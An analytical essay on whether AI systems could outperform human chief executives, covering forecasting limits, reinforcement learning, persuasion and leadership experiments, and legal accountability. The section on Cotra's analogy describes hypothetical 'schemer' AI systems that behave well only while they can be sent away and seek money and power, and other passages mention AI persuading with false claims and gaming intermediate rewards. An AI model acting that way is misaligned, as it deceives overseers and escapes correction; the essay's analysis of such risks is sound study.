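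The essay also has an argument for cases where the AI system does find a superb strategy. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Physicists needed centuries to arrive at quantum mechanics, but undergraduates learn it in a few years. So an AI adviser could perhaps explain the strategy to a human, who would then carry it out. On this view, an AI executive has an edge only with strategies that are excellent but impossible to explain.

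There may be more decisions that can't be briefly explained than the queen sacrifice suggests. A decision can rest on hundreds of small pieces of evidence that can't be summarised in an argument, even if it doesn't depend on a long chain of moves. Barak and Edelman consider this possibility, which they describe as a superhuman gut feeling, and say that nothing in the successes of deep learning supports it. That seems too strong, because deep learning became famous for recognising images, a task in which networks judge well but nobody can give a short reason for their judgements. In 2022 there was no evidence that such judgement extends to decisions whose results take years to appear.

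### Why forecasts run out

Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns mainly because the distant future is hard for everyone to predict. Meteorologists with powerful computers easily beat simple rules when they forecast tomorrow's weather, but for a day three months away they can do little better than give the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same of companies and economies, which depend on large numbers of unpredictable people, so that beyond some point brilliant and mediocre forecasters would rely on the same simple rule.

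The essay illustrates this with a sketched curve. A standard model of chaotic systems, in which small errors grow into large ones, makes the idea exact. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at e₀ and doubles every T days. After t days it is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T).

The forecast becomes useless when its error reaches some limit L, which is the error of the simple rule. Setting e(t) equal to L and solving for the time gives the length of a useful forecast:

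H = T × log₂(L/e₀).

Making measurements ten times more accurate cuts the initial error from e₀ to e₀/10. This adds T × log₂(10), or about 3.3T, to the forecast horizon H, however accurate the measurements already were. If errors double every two days, each tenfold improvement adds just under a week, and a millionfold improvement adds only about 40 days. If each tenfold improvement also costs ten times as much as the last, another week of foresight soon isn't worth the money.

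The formula is right if its assumptions hold, but several of them are doubtful for a company. Errors may not grow exponentially. If they grew in proportion to time, a tenfold improvement would make the useful forecast about ten times as long. The formula also assumes that the forecaster understands perfectly how the system works and lacks only precise data. Executives often misunderstand their markets, and a better theory of what customers want could extend the forecast by more than 3.3T. Other features of business make forecasting harder than the formula suggests. For example, a minister may upset a plan by resigning next year because of an illness he doesn't yet have, which no measurement taken today would reveal.

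The benefit also depends on the size of T, which Barak and Edelman don't estimate. If errors about a company's market doubled every six months, a tenfold improvement would add 20 months and a thousandfold improvement five years. Five years would cover much of the time it takes to learn whether a battery factory was a good idea. If errors doubled every month, even the thousandfold improvement would add only ten months.

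Some facts about the distant future aren't chaotic. One critic on the forum mentioned that astronomers can predict the sun's remaining lifespan of seven or eight billion years. Another noted that economic output and technology have kept growing for generations, which leaves plenty to plan for. Barak answered that a fairly simple rule captures most of the predictable part of the future, and that the rest is noise over long periods, which misleads complicated rules more easily than simple ones. This is convincing for the number of 18-year-olds in fifteen years' time, which anyone can estimate from a table of births. It is less convincing for technology, where a simple trend may show that batteries will get cheaper but not which chemistry will dominate.

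### Where better forecasts help most

The same formula implies that a better forecaster can have a large advantage over some time horizons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human executive's forecast starts with an error of 1% and an AI system's with an error of 0.1%, that errors double every year, and that a forecast is worthless once its error reaches 100%. The executive's forecast becomes worthless after about 6.6 years and the AI system's after about 10, so between those points only the AI system's forecast has any value.

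| Years ahead | Human's error | AI system's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 64% | 6.4% |
| 7 | 100% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The human's and the AI system's forecasts are both good at first, and an error of 1% rarely changes a decision. After seven years, the human's forecast is no better than a guess, while the AI system's is off by about an eighth. After ten years, neither is better than a guess. A commenter on the forum made the same point without numbers, arguing that extra intelligence helps most over intermediate time horizons, where good predictions are possible but difficult.

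Barak and Edelman agree that there is a "sweet spot", and cite forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions that are neither trivial nor hopeless. Their case against the AI executive depends on strategy lying well beyond that spot. In the table, a decision about a factory whose success won't be clear for seven years would lie inside the sweet spot. But if errors doubled every month, the human's forecast would fail after about seven months and the AI system's after ten, so neither would help with the factory decision.

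### Does the argument prove too much?

Several critics objected that, by the same argument, a gifted human strategist should do no better than an ordinary one, because neither could see far enough ahead for intelligence to matter. One asked whether this meant that business acumen, charisma and military genius don't exist.

Barak replied that he did believe in talent, but that success depends on both the person and the situation. Steve Jobs made Apple a giant but had much less success with NeXT, the computer company he founded between his two periods at Apple. Abraham Lincoln suited the challenge he faced but might have handled the 1970s energy crisis no better than anyone else. The critic answered that one could say the same of any field. A mathematician may prove a brilliant theorem in one area and get nowhere in another, but nobody concludes from this that mathematical talent hardly matters.

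Barak and Edelman claim that foresight has diminishing returns in strategy. The objection refutes the more extreme view that foresight is worth nothing, but it is weaker against their claim. A good executive can outperform a bad one by avoiding obvious blunders, and an executive who already avoids them may have little to gain from more foresight.

They support the claim with figures from Sweden, where chief executives of large companies scored lower on cognitive tests than doctors. Edelman later conceded that this might be the weakest point in the essay. One problem is that boards look for several qualities at once. If a chief executive has to be clever, charming and tireless, few will be in the top 0.1% for any one of these, even if more of each always helps. Edelman added that AI advisers might supply whatever intelligence a human executive lacks, so the argument about the two firms could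 still hold even if cleverer executives do better.

Barak and Edelman also argue from history. They say that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more discoveries, and that individual intelligence hasn't been the bottleneck for human achievement since the invention of language. A critic replied that achievement depends on both intelligence and tools such as books and computers. Tools have changed over history while brains have stayed much the same, so history shows how much tools matter but gives very little evidence about what much greater intelligence would add.

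The essay also expresses doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, since a clever adult may still fail to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. But a human is much better at this than another dog would be because, as one commenter noted, a person can distract the dog or offer it something it likes more.

### What a small lead is worth

Even if nobody can predict far ahead, a company may only need to predict slightly further than its rivals. One critic gave the example of an army that forecasts the weather one day further ahead than its enemy and attacks when the enemy isn't ready. In business, the first company to see that a mineral will run short can sign contracts for most of the supply without knowing what will happen twenty years later.

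This reply also applies to newer versions of the argument. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* doubts that anyone, however clever, could perfectly understand and control a large social system. That is very likely true, but an AI executive wouldn't need perfect understanding or control, because the human executives it competes with don't have them either.

The value of a one-day or one-month lead depends on what is at stake. A tiny lead can be worth billions if a single contract decides who dominates a market, but where several companies can prosper side by side, one that notices a mineral shortage a month late pays somewhat more for the mineral and carries on. A lead is also valuable only if it changes a decision, so a better forecast is worth nothing if both companies would have signed the contract anyway.

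A small improvement in accuracy can also produce a disproportionate improvement in results. The critic mentioned financial markets. Suppose an investor makes 1,000 independent bets at even odds, each time staking the share of her capital that maximises its long-run growth. If she is right 51% of the time, that share is 2%, and her capital typically grows by 22%. If she is right 55% of the time, the share is 10%, and her capital typically grows about 150-fold.

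A chief executive who makes five major decisions a year makes 50 in ten years, rather than 1,000 independent bets. Over 50 bets, the investor who is right 51% of the time typically gains 1%, and the one who is right 55% of the time gains 28%. That difference is still large for a company, but much smaller than the earlier one. The objection is strong for a trading firm and for any business that makes thousands of similar decisions, such as an insurer setting prices. It is much weaker for the rare commitments that make up long-term strategy, especially when they all depend on the same bet.

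### Correcting course

A driver can follow a winding road in fog without knowing where it leads, provided she can see the next bend and turn in time. An executive who notices changes early and reacts quickly has less need to predict them. In the model of doubling errors, someone who takes a fresh measurement every r days never has an error larger than

e₀ × 2^(r/T).

If errors double every six months, they grow fourfold between yearly market reviews but only about 12% between monthly ones. An AI executive could review the market every hour, but reducing that growth from 12% to almost nothing would hardly change a decision, so outside a crisis, speed also has diminishing returns.

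Quick correction works only if the company can still reverse the decision. Executive decisions are by definition hard to reverse, and a half-built battery factory is worth little. Executives can make some decisions easier to reverse, for example by building a third of the factory first and extending it if demand appears, though this usually costs more per battery. This approach also works for a human chief executive with AI advisers, who can receive the same warnings, although she may not have time to deal with all of them.

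Barak favours short steps. He argued on the forum that simple strategies often beat elaborate ones in a chaotic world, and that a company may sacrifice profit for growth but must make measurable progress on something. An early draft of the essay cited cockroaches and crocodiles, which have long survived with simple strategies.

If good strategy consists of short steps, each with a measurable result, that weakens Barak and Edelman's position, because such steps look a lot like the short-term work at which they expect AI to excel. An AI executive could win by taking each ordinary step slightly better and sooner, without a grand plan that no human could follow. Barak and Edelman could rightly answer that the human-led firm would use AI for the same steps. But the human's contribution would then be to choose which measure to improve, and the essay gives no reason why AI should be worse at that.

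### A thousand steps without a mistake

Barak and Edelman's second argument is that reinforcement learning, which developers use to train AI systems, depends on successful attempts. If the reward comes only at the end of a long sequence of actions and each step might lead to a dead end, the system rarely reaches the reward and has little to learn from.

Suppose each step in a strategy has a 1% chance of ending in failure. The chance of getting through n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004%, or one in 23,000, for 1,000 steps. A chess program can play 23,000 games in a short time, has a limited number of legal moves to choose from, and can return to an earlier position to try something else. A company can't undo the effect of a failed product on its customers, and nobody can run 23,000 companies for ten years to find the one that succeeds.

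The calculation is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumed 1% failure rate per step. A system with a 0.1% failure rate completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth therefore lets a system complete tasks ten times as long, whereas in the forecasting model an equally large improvement in measurement adds only a fixed 3.3T to the forecast horizon.

A system can also recover from a dead end. If it makes mistakes at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, its effective failure rate is 0.1%. Such repair works well in software, where a programmer can undo a change, but poorly with an acquisition, which is hard to reverse.

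Developers can also reward progress along the way, such as a signed contract or a lower cost per battery, instead of waiting for the final reward, although a system might then learn to improve these measures in ways that harm the company. Or they can train a system on short tasks and hope that it applies what it learned to long ones. One commenter on the forum argued that most planning is itself a short activity. A manager might spend only an afternoon thinking about the next ten years. Even the language models of 2022, trained only to predict the next word, had learned a good deal about how events unfold over years.

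Barak and Edelman give little weight to what a system could learn on the job. They estimate that a worker takes in about ten pages a day, or 2 million tokens a year, while future AI systems would train on a trillion tokens. The worker would need half a million years to catch up (the essay says 5 million, apparently by mistake). They conclude that developers will mostly determine a system's abilities before a company uses it. But the comparison also favours the AI system, which will have read about the rise and fall of far more companies than any executive could.

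Human executives face the same shortage of feedback. Someone who makes five major decisions a year for twenty years sees the results of at most 100, many of them late and distorted by luck. AI may well be worse at strategy than at programming because long tasks are hard to learn from, but that difficulty doesn't by itself suggest that AI will be no better at strategy than people, who learned under similar conditions.

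### What has changed since 2022

One of the essay's premises is clearly out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances had come from other methods. By late 2025, AI companies were putting large resources into training language models with reinforcement learning. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a chain of suppliers that build practice environments where AI models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Reinforcement learning has since driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics.

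AI systems can also complete longer tasks than the 2022 discussion suggested. Barak had written on the forum that the existing way of training AI almost directly contradicted long-term goals, because it needed billions of rounds of quick feedback. When asked whether he would bet against AI systems working mostly on their own for long periods in 2026, he answered that such a system would break its work into pieces, each with progress that humans could understand, much as a self-driving car gets from New York to Los Angeles in many short stretches. METR's recent estimates suggest that the best models can complete software tasks that take a human about a working week. Such tasks can involve many steps, so the models now either make far fewer mistakes or repair them much more easily.

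That weakens the dead-end argument as a practical forecast, but most of these gains come from tasks with answers a computer can check. Patel questions how far this approach can go. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is little point in training so many separate skills into them beforehand, and that companies close to having such a model wouldn't do so much of it. Executives depend on learning on the job more than most workers do, because much of what matters is specific to one company at one time.

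The essay's central prediction has held up better than its view of reinforcement learning. AI has advanced fastest on work that people can grade soon after it is finished, as Barak and Edelman expected. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) describes AI agents as increasingly proficient at isolated short tasks such as software engineering and customer service, but describes their ability to work towards distant goals under uncertainty as largely untested. The lack of testing is consistent with either view of how well AI will do at such work.

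Barak's more recent comments don't settle the matter either. In *State of AI safety*, Barak (2026) wrote early in the year that capabilities were still improving exponentially. He also noted that models can now monitor other models, a use of AI the essay had recommended. Rapid progress doesn't contradict the essay, which assumed that AI would become far more capable than people in many fields.

Exponential progress could still bring diminishing returns. Suppose that AI systems' knowledge of the present state of a market became ten times more precise every year, which is far from certain. By the formula, useful forecasts would become 3.3T longer each year. If errors about the market double every six months, that is 20 months a year, and AI would soon be able to forecast beyond the opening of the battery factory. If errors double every week, it is 23 days a year.

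## The case that leading people takes more than good decisions

Patel, Barak and Edelman argue mainly about how much better an AI system's decisions could be. Other critics think this leaves out much of what makes a leader. Some believe that a good strategy starts from a new idea about how the world works, and that a system trained on old text can't have one. Others expect that staff, investors and customers won't follow a machine, or insist that a company needs a human who can answer for what it does.

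These objections would limit AI in different ways, though people often treat them as one. A system without new ideas would make worse decisions, while a system that nobody followed would make good decisions that were never carried out. A system that the law barred from executive office might still be better than any human at both deciding and persuading.

### Beliefs that go against the data

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Felin and Holweg argue that AI and people think in fundamentally different ways. A language model learns which words tend to go together in trillions of words of existing text, so in their view it can only restate what people have already written. People can form a theory about what causes something and then test it with experiments. Such a theory may start from a belief that goes beyond the available evidence or even against it, which Felin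 and Holweg call a data-belief asymmetry.

Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and concluded that people would never fly. The physicist Lord Kelvin agreed. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896. In 1903, after Samuel Langley's machine failed, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks after Langley's failure.

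Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother divided the task into the three problems of lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at how much birds weighed, but the brothers studied how birds positioned their wings in a turn. They found that Lilienthal's figures overestimated lift, and built a wind tunnel to measure it for wings of different shapes. These measurements weren't in any existing records, and the brothers knew which ones to make only because they had a theory of flight.

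Felin and Holweg think the most valuable business opportunities also rest on beliefs that competitors don't share. If every carmaker asks the same AI model whether to build a battery factory, they may all get the same answer, and then none gains an advantage. Felin and Holweg accept that AI suits routine decisions that resemble past ones, but they expect humans to keep making the rare and uncertain ones, which include most executive decisions.

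The flight example is weaker evidence than it seems that people can outdo prediction machines. Kelvin and LeConte were people too, so it shows only that two brothers outdid nearly everyone else. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose a case that turned out well, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is delusional or ahead of its time.

Acting on an unlikely idea doesn't require believing it, either. Suppose an investor in 1903 gave powered flight a 2% chance and expected success to be worth 100 times the cost of trying. The expected return was twice the cost, so she should have paid for the attempt. An AI system that believed things strictly in proportion to the evidence could reach the same decision. But this calculation wouldn't have led anyone to build a wind tunnel. Someone still had to see that lift was a separate problem and work out how to measure it. Felin and Holweg's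 case is stronger on this point.

### Whether AI can have new ideas

One early reply is that a model will produce contrarian views if a user asks for them. In *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, Hunter (2024) asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whether a table is conscious, and it answered no. When he told it to be a creative scientist looking for unexpected theories, it answered that the table might have some rudimentary awareness. So a model can produce a view that most of its training text contradicts, but picking out the one such view worth testing is much harder.

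Hunter also argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, just as a text is a sequence of words. A model that can learn to predict the next word could therefore learn to choose the next action. He agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model that can't act on the world can't discover anything new about it, but he sees no reason why models should remain unable to act.

Developments since 2024 favour Hunter. Developers now train models on the results of their actions as well as on text, so Felin and Holweg's description of them as next-word predictors is out of date. They also cited a puzzle test by the AI researcher François Chollet, which they thought showed that AI systems couldn't solve problems they hadn't seen before. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that this model had scored 97.5% on the original version of the test. The result refutes the general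 claim about new problems but doesn't settle the one about strategy, because the puzzles are small coloured grids with definite answers. Felin and Holweg acknowledged in a footnote that future systems might replicate the reasoning they consider human.

Felipe Csaszar, whose experiment compared business plans edited by GPT-3.5 with human ones, defends AI in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a debate he published with Chatterji and other colleagues in 2026. He points out that humans, too, learn only from the past. AI could find new strategies by search, much as a chess program finds moves by roughly evaluating positions and searching through billions of possibilities. One AI agent could propose a plan, a second could criticise it, a third could play the competitors and a fourth the customers. He adds that just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, AI needn't think like people to get better results.

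Search works in chess because the rules determine who has won. A program that evaluates business plans would have to learn from past companies, and might give a low mark to the kind of plan that Felin and Holweg have in mind. In the Back Bay Battery study, a simulation of a battery maker, AI models favoured the existing business, which fits this worry.

In a very large search, errors in evaluation can also make the top-rated plan look much better than it is. Suppose a million plans are equally good, and the evaluator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The top-rated plan will look almost five standard deviations better than the average one, purely by luck. Csaszar recognises this problem, and thinks AI can do strategy only if researchers make strategy verifiable, for example by testing how well a system predicts how share prices react to companies' announcements.

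In the same debate, Felin repeats a thought experiment about a language model trained on everything written up to 1633. Its output would describe Galileo's theory that the earth moves around the sun as delusional, because nearly all of its training texts put the earth at the centre. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained models on text with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946, so researchers can test the idea on later discoveries. A fair test would compare such a model with well-informed people of the same period, most of whom also missed the discovery.

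Even if Felin is right, his objection doesn't apply equally to all of strategy. The introductory essay to the journal issue in which the debate appeared, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, sorts strategic questions into four levels:

1. What will happen if the present trend continues? A company may forecast sales to decide how many people to hire.
2. What happens if the company does something familiar? It may want to know whether discount coupons cause people to buy.
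3. What would happen if it did something that has worked elsewhere? Apple reasoned that designing its own chips would help its laptops, as it had helped its phones.
4. What would have to be true for something entirely new to work? This is the Wright brothers' question.

Felin and Holweg's objection is strongest at level 4. An AI executive that never had an original idea could still far outperform its human rivals on the other questions, and many companies do well without inventing a new kind of business. The essay leaves open whether AI will need causal reasoning to succeed at the highest level.

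### Persuading people

Even a good plan achieves little if investors won't fund it and staff won't carry it out. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think the best people are already close to the limit of what is possible at such tasks.

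*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI against skilled persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it, and rated it again. In the first of these experiments, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, which chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

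The humans were well prepared. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuader could win £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
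|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters outperformed ordinary people by 5.0 points, only slightly more than AI's lead over the coached debaters. So the range of human skill was a poor guide to how far a persuader could surpass it. In the researchers' estimates, no individual persuader scored above the AI average, though a sample of a few hundred people with a limited number of conversations each is too small to rule out a rare genius.

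AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached group fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The limits also cut AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of such claims strongly predicted persuasiveness, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. In Bostrom's terms, this looks like speed superintelligence rather than quality superintelligence.

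In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and 18 professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

These results contradict the broad view that skilled humans are close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and giving away part of a £1 bonus requires very little. An executive who asks staff to accept a pay cut is asking them to act against their interests, but one who convinces investors that a battery factory will be profitable is not, provided the claim is true. Much of an executive's persuasion is probably of the second kind.

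The study's setting also differs from a company. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders and participants were strangers, that the participants had chosen to take part, and that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested. A leader also has to keep people's support for years, but the effects in the study faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

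How far the advantage carries over depends on how an AI executive would talk to people. It would lose most of its speed in a meeting, because listeners can't follow several people's worth of speech at once, but it could use all of it in private text conversations. A human chief executive who gave each of 100,000 employees 14 minutes would need more than seven years of 62.5-hour weeks. Copies of an AI system could hold all the conversations in an afternoon, and repeat them whenever the effect wore off. Employees might not welcome this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, but employees can't ignore their boss as easily as readers can ignore a message.

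### Negotiating and leading a team

Negotiation involves both persuasion and decisions. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system for the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players make private promises and then move simultaneously. Over 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) reports on two dozen further games. Cicero still beat people consistently in these games because its strategy made up for its weakness at persuading and deceiving them.

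A negotiator's manner can matter even when both negotiators are AIs. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for AI negotiators, then ran more than 100,000 negotiations between the AIs. Warm negotiators tended to get better results, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. The study compared sets of instructions with each other, so it doesn't show whether AI negotiates better than people.

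Leading a team takes different skills again. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) gave teams of four a puzzle, such as finding out why a machine had broken down. Each member had clues that nobody else knew, and the leader had to collect them by asking questions and then give an answer. Each of the 249 leaders led six randomly assigned teams of people and six teams of AI agents. This let the researchers separate the leader's contribution from luck in the choice of followers.

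A leader one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for a leader one standard deviation below. People who were good at leading AI agents were usually good at leading people. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correction for noise in both tests. The square of 0.81 is about 0.66, so roughly a third of the variation in skill at leading people is not explained by skill at leading AI agents. Emotion may account for some of that third, since leaders who expressed positive feelings did better with human teams but not with AI teams.

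Good leaders asked more questions, and their teams took turns more often in conversation. The number of words spoken made no difference. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, AI persuaded people by presenting many facts. An AI executive that relied on this might win every argument with a regional manager and never hear that a supplier is about to go bankrupt. It could learn to ask questions instead, and it would have more time than any human to listen to the answers.

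In Weidmann and colleagues' experiment, AI systems were only followers. The same design would also work with an AI system leading randomly chosen human teams. But solving a puzzle with strangers involves no promotions, layoffs or shared history, all of which affect how staff respond to a chief executive.

### Who answers for the decisions

Even an AI system that people would happily follow couldn't sit on most boards. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human rather than a company. Britain requires at least one director to be a natural person. In Germany, the requirement applies to every member of a stock corporation's management board, including the chief executive. Courts can order directors to pay damages or ban them from office, but these penalties would have little effect on an AI system, which has no money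 or career to lose.

Delaware's rule applies to directors, not to the chief executives they appoint. But an AI system isn't a legal person, so a human would probably hold the title and let the system decide. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a similar arrangement, in which he could stay on as the company's public face. He told a podcast in November 2025 that it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI didn't become the first big company with an AI chief executive. He thinks the main obstacle is that people may not accept a machine with the power to hire and fire them.

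In The Business Times' *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?*, Nick Butler and Sverre Spoelstra, who study organisations at Swedish universities, call this plan a reversal of the Mechanical Turk. The Turk was an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Altman's company would look human from the outside but have a machine inside.

A human figurehead would satisfy the law and might reassure employees, but it isn't clear what this person would be answerable for. If they can't follow the reasons for a strategy, as in Barak and Edelman's example of the queen sacrifice, they can only approve it on trust or block it without good grounds. They would be blamed for decisions they didn't make. That is a serious objection, though human chief executives already answer for many decisions that others in the company made.

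None of this is evidence of how well an AI system would decide. British law also bars anyone under 16 from being a director, which may well be wise but doesn't show how well a gifted 15-year-old would run a company. For this reason, the introductory essay *Can AI Do Strategy?* separates how well AI decides from whether it is given the authority to decide. It suggests that organisations will hand decisions to AI where they can measure its performance, regardless of how deep its reasoning is. Executive decisions take years to judge, so boards may refuse to delegate them long after AI has become better than executives at making them, or may delegate them too early because a system sounds convincing.

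A company gains less from a more competent AI executive if the AI has to wait for permission to act. If a human board that meets every two months has to approve each major decision, an AI executive that decides in a minute will still wait a month on average. A company with looser rules could act sooner, but would have nobody to stop a bad decision.

### Imitated care

Butler and Spoelstra have a more basic objection than the legal one. They concede that AI might do the job better if a chief executive's only task were to maximise efficiency and growth. But they argue that people also want leaders with empathy and ethical judgement, and that a chatbot is as incapable of true leadership as a dishwasher is of falling in love. An AI chief executive might convince employees that it cared about them, they say, but "none of this would be true".

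This argument assumes that AI systems have no feelings or ethical judgement, which Butler and Spoelstra assert without arguing for it. It also assumes that leadership requires real care and not just the effects of care. If employees under an AI executive did better work, stayed longer and felt fairly treated, Butler and Spoelstra would still have to say that nobody was leading them. Defining leadership that way makes their claim true by definition, so nothing follows from it about the company's results, though there may be good moral reasons not to want a boss who only pretends to care. Csaszar uses the same dishwasher comparison to make the opposite point, that a machine doesn't need to clean plates the way people do.

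Imitating care seems to work in short conversations. In the charity experiment, participants rated AI as more empathetic than the professional fundraisers, although the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. A company is a harder test, because employees see a leader's actions as well as hearing their words. A chief executive who cares about the staff may keep them on through a recession even if profits fall, whereas a system that only imitates care might dismiss them once keeping them became expensive. Employees who expected this would trust the system less from the start and might not tell it bad news. Human executives also praise their staff and then dismiss them, so an AI executive could earn more trust than they do without being perfect. It would have to keep its promises even when they were expensive to keep, and employees can judge that without knowing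 whether it feels anything.

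## What comparisons with children, experts and chess engines show

No AI system has spent years running a large company, so people argue from comparisons. An AI executive might be to a human one what an adult is to a child, an expert to a novice, or a chess program to a grandmaster. Researchers have studied all three gaps, which have quite different causes.

### An eight-year-old with a trillion dollars

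In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared people choosing a very capable AI system with an eight-year-old who must hire an adult. In the passage quoted in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, the child has inherited a $1 trillion company, has no trusted adult to ask, and needs someone to run the company, invest her money and make the decisions a parent would make. She sees no CVs and can't check references, so she has to choose using an interview or work trial that she designs herself. Some applicants are "saints" who want to help her, some are "sycophants" who only want to please her for now, and some are "schemers" who want her money and power.

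Cotra argues that it is hard to judge someone much more able than oneself. Her story assumes the size of the gap in ability, so it can't be evidence for it. The story would make the same point with a much smaller gap, as long as the owner couldn't tell good work from bad. For example, most shareholders of a chip maker couldn't run the company or say whether its chief executive had chosen the right chip design, even though the chief executive has the same kind of mind as they do.

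Cold Takes also describes ways the child could cope. She could limit what the person she hires is allowed to do, or have the candidates criticise each other so she only needs to check simple facts. A board could do both with an AI executive. The work trial is less reliable, because it only shows how candidates behave while the child can still send them away.

Barak and Edelman remark that a clever adult may fail to get a toy from a child, while in Cotra's example a schemer gets an entire company from a child. Both are plausible, because the adult's advantage is greatest where the child can't see what is happening to her. She wants the toy and knows at once when it is gone, but she wouldn't notice if her company sold a factory too cheaply to the schemer's brother. Similarly, an AI executive might find it about as hard as a human would to talk staff into a pay cut, but much easier to win the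 board's approval for a deal whose costs appear ten years later.

### How strategic reasoning grows with age

If adults were better than children at running companies mainly because they reason better, experiments on strategic reasoning should show a large gap. In *Steps of Reasoning in Children and Adolescents*, Brocas and Carrillo (2021) measured strategic reasoning with a three-player game, which Marginal Revolution's *Are You More Strategic than a Fifth Grader?* (2021) explains. Each player picks an object with a shape, a colour and a letter. Player 3 earns a prize by matching a given shape. Player 2 must match the colour of player 3's object, and player 1 must match the letter of player 2's object. All three choose at the same time, so player 1 has to work out how player 2 will reason about player 3.

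Correct play became more common until fifth grade, at about age eleven, and then levelled off. Most participants played correctly either in every role or only as player 3, who doesn't need to think about anyone else. Some very young children always played correctly, while a significant minority of young adults couldn't manage two steps of reasoning.

The levelling off is partly due to the game. Once a child always plays correctly, she can't improve, however much her reasoning develops. A harder game leaves more room to improve. Alfonso, Brañas Garza and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Minds to Win*, tested 1,662 Spanish pupils aged 8 to 18. In their game, two players each receive a different card from a deck numbered 1 to 10, see only their own, and choose "pass" or "see". If both pass, each gets 5 points. If either chooses "see", the higher card gets 10 points and the lower card gets 1.

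A sensible player passes with low cards and chooses "see" from some card upwards. Half of the children aged 8 to 10 and three quarters of those aged 16 to 18 followed a consistent rule of this kind. Random choices would fit such a rule only about 2% of the time (of the 1,024 ways to assign the two choices to ten cards, 20 switch at most once), so even the youngest children had understood a good deal.

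No age group had learned to adapt to a change in the rules. In the original game, a player's choice matters only if the other player passes, which people do with low cards, so it pays to choose "see" with a middling card, then with a slightly lower one, and so on down to a 2. In another version, the players compare cards only if both choose "see". The choice then matters only against someone who likes their card, so the same reasoning leads players to hold out for higher cards, up to a 10. Alfonso and colleagues didn't expect anyone to follow this reasoning all the way, but they expected good players to be more cautious in the second version, and no age group was.

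Executives face the same problem when they buy companies. An owner who knows more than the buyer accepts an offer mainly when the company is worth less than the offer, so a buyer should consider what acceptance would reveal before deciding what to bid. *Adverse Selection and Contingent Reasoning in Preadolescents and Teenagers* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2022) found that even 11-year-olds grasped this principle in a simplified game, though they didn't always choose the best price. Experienced investors and entrepreneurs tend to overpay in auctions where the most optimistic bidder wins. It seems possible to do this kind of reasoning better than adults do, and an AI that worked through each case carefully could do so.

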